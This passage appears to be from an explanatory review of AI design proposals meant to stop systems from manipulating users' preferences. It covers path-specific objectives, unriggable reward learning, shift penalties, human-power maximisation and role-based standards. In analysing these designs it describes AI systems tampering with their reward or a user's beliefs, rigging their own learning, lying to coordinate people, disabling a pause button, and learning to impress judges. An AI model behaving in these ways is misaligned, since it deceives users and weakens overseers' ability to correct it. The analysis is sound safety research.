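Under current-reward optimisation, the agent instead scores every future state by the reward function it has now. At step $k$ it maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R_{\theta_k}(s_t)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the standard in force at step $k$ and $m$ is the last step. Rewriting the reward function for later steps doesn't raise this sum directly, but it does change what the agent will do later. An agent that plans for this avoids the user, because after a correction it would stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents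 or to let the user change it.

If Alice's present standard replaces the reward function, an assistant that plans for change will try to keep her worried about her health. One that ignores future change will follow her new wishes at the next update. But the proof that this second assistant has no reason to influence her assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it can't directly affect the state of the world. A computer program's reward function may meet that condition, but Alice's standard doesn't, because what she wants affects what she eats. An assistant that scores her dinners by her present standard could gain by frightening her further, since she eats more vegetables when frightened.

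Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a design that also covers this route. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. The designer picks a default policy and predicts how the person's evaluative states would develop under it. The system then scores each action $a$ as if she would develop that way whatever it did:

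$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(\xi) \mid \mathrm{do}(a),\ \mathrm{do}(\theta = \bar\theta)\big]$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the predicted course, and "do" means the designer sets the value by hand in a simulation. An assistant built this way would score a soothing conversation as if Alice stayed as worried as she would otherwise have been, so it would gain nothing from calming or frightening her.

In a small test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes her into the water and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its options as if she stayed where she was, so it gives up the larger reward and takes the long route, as the designers intended.

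The method depends heavily on the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify these scores beyond a single step, so a developer needs further assumptions about how the person would have changed. Carroll and colleagues group the design with natural-shifts reward, and both would still push Derek into life as a poet, which he comes to hate.

### Influence as a side effect

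A path-specific system can still change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earned a point for each click, and users grew more interested in the topics it showed them. The path-specific versions slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

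Accuracy itself made the drift worse in this simulation, because a recommender that predicts well shows people the same topics more often, and repetition strengthens their interest. An earlier method moved recommenders between groups of users so that they would benefit less from changing any one group. This slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

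Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, *stability*: actions not aimed at changing the delicate part of the world must be unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. But if the articles a reader finds most interesting also radicalise her, an accurate recommender will radicalise her even though its objective doesn't reward doing so. Designers can disprove stability with one counterexample, but they have no general way to prove it.

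The system also adapts to changes it has caused by accident. If the agent in the ice-cream test knocks the person into the river through a random error, it then takes the short path. This is often sensible, since staying off the path won't get her out of the water. Similarly, a recommender that has accidentally given someone a taste for conspiracy theories will go on to satisfy that taste.

### Learning that the system cannot steer

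Many systems have to learn what people want while already acting on what they have learned. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when such a system can steer its own learning. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice. Reward is easier to get as a banker, so the child scores 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

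Let $P(R \mid \xi)$ be the probability that the system settles on reward function $R$ after history $\xi$. The reward function it should expect to end up with under policy $\pi$ is, on average,

$$\sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid \xi)\, R$$

The learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, this average is the same for every policy, and *riggable* otherwise. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

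A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not alter. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, the process is unriggable, because the child's choice of parent doesn't change the odds. It is still influenceable, because that choice determines the answer whenever the parents disagree.

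This gap can matter a lot. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is meant to be a win for its own side. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse that goal. The final goal is equally likely to be a white victory whether or not the program does this, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

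Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid with a father close by, a mother further away, money for bankers and a stethoscope for doctors. They compared an ordinary learner, which accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, with one that uses the answer it would have got by going straight to the mother. The scores take the mother's answer as correct:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Learner tied to the mother's answer |
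|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother although it knows her answer: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the middle row, the ordinary learner can predict the answer it would get, and it avoids both parents so that it never counts that answer. The results show that steering occurs in a simple setting, but they can't show that the mother is the right person to ask, because the researchers stipulated that.

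The more successful learner follows a counterfactual rule, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a note in an envelope. A system that must maximise whatever reward somebody writes on the note in an hour's time can write the note itself. Forging the note would not help if the system instead had to maximise the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched the system on, because a forged note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

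Under this rule, the assistant would serve the wishes Alice would have had without it, or with a harmless substitute in its place. This protects her from an assistant that persuades her to want something else, but it can lead the assistant to dismiss what she now asks for. Everitt and colleagues note that such a system may ignore a real correction that would not have occurred in the imagined history. They also warn that a system with a strong incentive to learn what someone wants might interrogate them forcefully.

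Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers would have to settle much of the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking. This is awkward when people's standards change, because the developers may also come to think they chose the wrong learning rule.

### Penalising departures from a baseline

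A penalty can count side effects as well as influence that the system gains from. For their 2022 simulated recommender, Carroll and colleagues built one by adding up the three standards they had used to value its items: users' tastes at the time ($u_t$), their original tastes ($u_0$) and their tastes under random recommendations ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$). If $x_t$ is the item a user picks, the objective is

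$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(u_t \cdot x_t + u_0 \cdot x_t + u_t^{\text{rnd}} \cdot x_t\big)\Big]$$

Each product measures how well the item suits those tastes. A recommender that converts a folk fan to techno scores well on the first term but badly on the others. It can introduce her to music that suits both her old and new tastes without losing any score, so the objective penalizes a change only to the extent that it is worse by her earlier standards.

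With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender scored about 30 per cent lower by users' current tastes. Its scores by the other two standards rose from below zero to 6.21 and 4.57, and the sum of all three rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Since the researchers trained the recommender to maximise that sum, its rise mainly confirms that the training worked. Users' tastes also stayed visibly closer to both baselines, which is better evidence that the penalty worked as intended.

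Companies cannot observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated sessions of clicks, then used it in place of users to train new recommenders. Tested on the original simulated users, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network predicted 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked them correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the unpenalised recommender, which pushed users hardest. A company relying on the network would therefore make its largest errors about the recommenders that could do the most harm.

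The method also assumes that the developer knows how people's tastes translate into choices. A moderately wrong assumption did little damage in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, but they expect real users to change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change. The penalty is also deliberately cautious, so it would discourage a recommender from leading someone to music she would hate at first and later love, unless random suggestions would probably have led her to it anyway.

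### Giving people more power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid estimating what anyone actually wants. Their system would increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states that a person $h$ might want to bring about, and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that she would succeed from state $s$ if she had that goal. Her power, in bits, is

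$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can reach any of eight goals with certainty, her power is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliability. When $\zeta$ is 2, two options that always work give her 1 bit, while four that each work half the time give her $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

The system then combines everyone's power in a way that discourages concentrating it. With the recommended settings, no gain to someone who already has at least one bit of power can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. The system also maximises "softly", meaning that it favours actions with higher scores but sometimes takes lower-scoring ones, partly because the measure may have left out something important.

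An assistant with this objective would gain nothing directly from making Alice content with burgers, because the formula doesn't include her contentment. Letting her become seriously ill would lower its score, since illness would make many goals impossible for her to achieve. This is an advantage over objectives that reward satisfaction.

However, $V_h$ depends not only on her options but also on the system's model of her habits, of how reliably she picks the best action, and of what she expects other people to do. Heitzig and Potham let social norms shape both the habits and the expectations. The system can therefore raise her measured power by changing her, as well as by changing her circumstances. Suppose she has four possible goals and would achieve each half the time. With $\zeta$ at 2, raising each chance to 90 per cent increases her measured power from 0 bits to $\log_2(4 \times 0.81)$,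 or about 1.7. Either good teaching or a useful lie might produce this increase.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. For instance, it could tell everyone who fishes a lake that the others will cut the nets of anyone who overfishes. If people believed this, the fish would survive and everyone would have more options later. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people expect of others and what those others do. That would discourage this lie, but it would not stop the system from reshaping people's habits or entrenching a norm to make them easier to coordinate.

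The measure also depends on how goals are counted. If eating at each of ten restaurants counts as a separate goal and recovering from an illness counts as one, the measure will favour restaurants. A designer can choose a better list, but must then decide which possibilities matter, and the measure was meant to avoid that decision. Even with a fixed list, some results are odd. If each option serves a different goal, the system will offer about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. For $\zeta = 2$ and an invented $\beta$ of 3, that is 19 options, and the person would pick the wrong one nearly half the time.

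Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without that knowledge. But there was only one person, so the robot had no opportunity to mislead people about each other.

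### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiated standards instead of a single objective that covers everything people care about. In their view, a system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. They expect many AI systems to follow many different standards, much as judges and salesmen do.

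Developers who took this approach would need to collect different judgements from the people who rate a system's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with preferences about everything at once. Alice may prefer the reply that soothes her and still recognise that a good adviser would have mentioned her blood test. Asking what a good adviser would do brings out the second judgement, and other people can answer that question too, even if they have never used her assistant.

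The main drawback of the approach is that standards don't rank every possible outcome. When honesty and kindness conflict, or nobody foresaw the situation, the assistant has no overall score to decide by. The paper sets out a research agenda, so developers still have to show they can train systems to follow such standards reliably.

Some developers already publish documents of roughly this kind. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the assistant to consider users' long-term interests and not to encourage dependence for its own sake. Under the constitution, whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its assistant to support people's ties to the wider world and to avoid language that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

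Anthropic's criterion can allow for people who are happy to have an assistant write all their code, but a long relationship with the assistant may affect what they endorse. OpenAI's criterion is easier for outsiders to check, because friends can see whether someone has stopped calling them. But it would miss a user who has plenty of friends and has let the assistant decide her political views.

### Ten years with one adviser

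Joan is thirty and wants to become a partner in her law firm. She discusses work, money and family with the same assistant every week. In the sixth year, she tells it that she wants to leave the law and raise sheep. She might have come to this anyway, or six years of remarks about stress might have led her there. The designs would handle her announcement differently:

| Design | What the assistant tends to do |
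|---|---|
| Current-reward optimisation that plans for change | Tries from the first year to keep her wanting the partnership |
| Current-reward optimisation that ignores change | Helps her leave once her new wish has replaced the old one |
| Path-specific objective | Helps her leave, and predicts her future wishes from the new one |
| Counterfactual learning | Helps only if it thinks she would have wanted this without its advice |
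| Penalty for induced shifts | Looks for a plan that also suits her earlier wishes, such as a year's leave |
| Human power | Helps her keep both careers open, whichever she prefers |
| Adviser's role | Goes through the finances and her reasons, and leaves the decision to her |

The last response looks best, but partly because it relies on what we already know about good advisers. The right behavior would be less obvious in a role no human has filled, such as a companion who is available at every hour for a decade.

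Slow drift is harder to deal with than a single announcement. Suppose each weekly conversation makes Joan value security slightly more, by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, which adds up to 52 points over ten years. A path-specific assistant that starts each prediction from her present standards has no incentive to cause or reverse this drift. A penalty based on her wishes at thirty would count the whole change, but it would also count changes that would have happened anyway, unless the developers could predict what she would have wanted at forty without the assistant. If their prediction could be wrong by 60 points, they could not distinguish the assistant's influence from the ordinary changes of a decade.

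Some of these problems get worse as systems become more capable. Everitt and colleagues intend their designs to remain free of tampering incentives however capable the agent becomes, and their argument holds if their assumptions do. But removing an incentive doesn't limit side effects. Joan will consult a more capable assistant more often and follow its advice more closely, so each conversation may change her more, even though the assistant gains nothing from changing her. The version that plans for change is worse, because as it becomes more capable, it gets better at stopping her from reconsidering.

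A more capable assistant could predict more accurately what Joan would have become without it, which would help both the counterfactual learner and the penalty, but nobody could check those predictions directly. It could also find histories in which the developers' model of her is wrong, and a system trained to maximise a score will tend to exploit such errors.

Under the power objective, a stronger system can open up more options for Joan, but it also has more ways to change her habits and beliefs. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the system would usually disable a button that destroys it and keep one that pauses it. If it thought itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too, reasoning that a pause would leave people less able to pursue their goals. They call for independent attempts to find failures before anyone relies on the approach.

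A role-based assistant needn't maximize any measure of Joan's life, which removes one source of trouble. But developers would still have to train it on somebody's judgement of how well it fills the role, and a capable system could learn to impress the judges. Outside judges are harder to influence than Joan is, but if they rate one conversation at a time, each of the 520 may look like good advice. The standard would have to cover the whole relationship, for instance by requiring the assistant to refer her to a human adviser now and then and letting that adviser read the earlier conversations.
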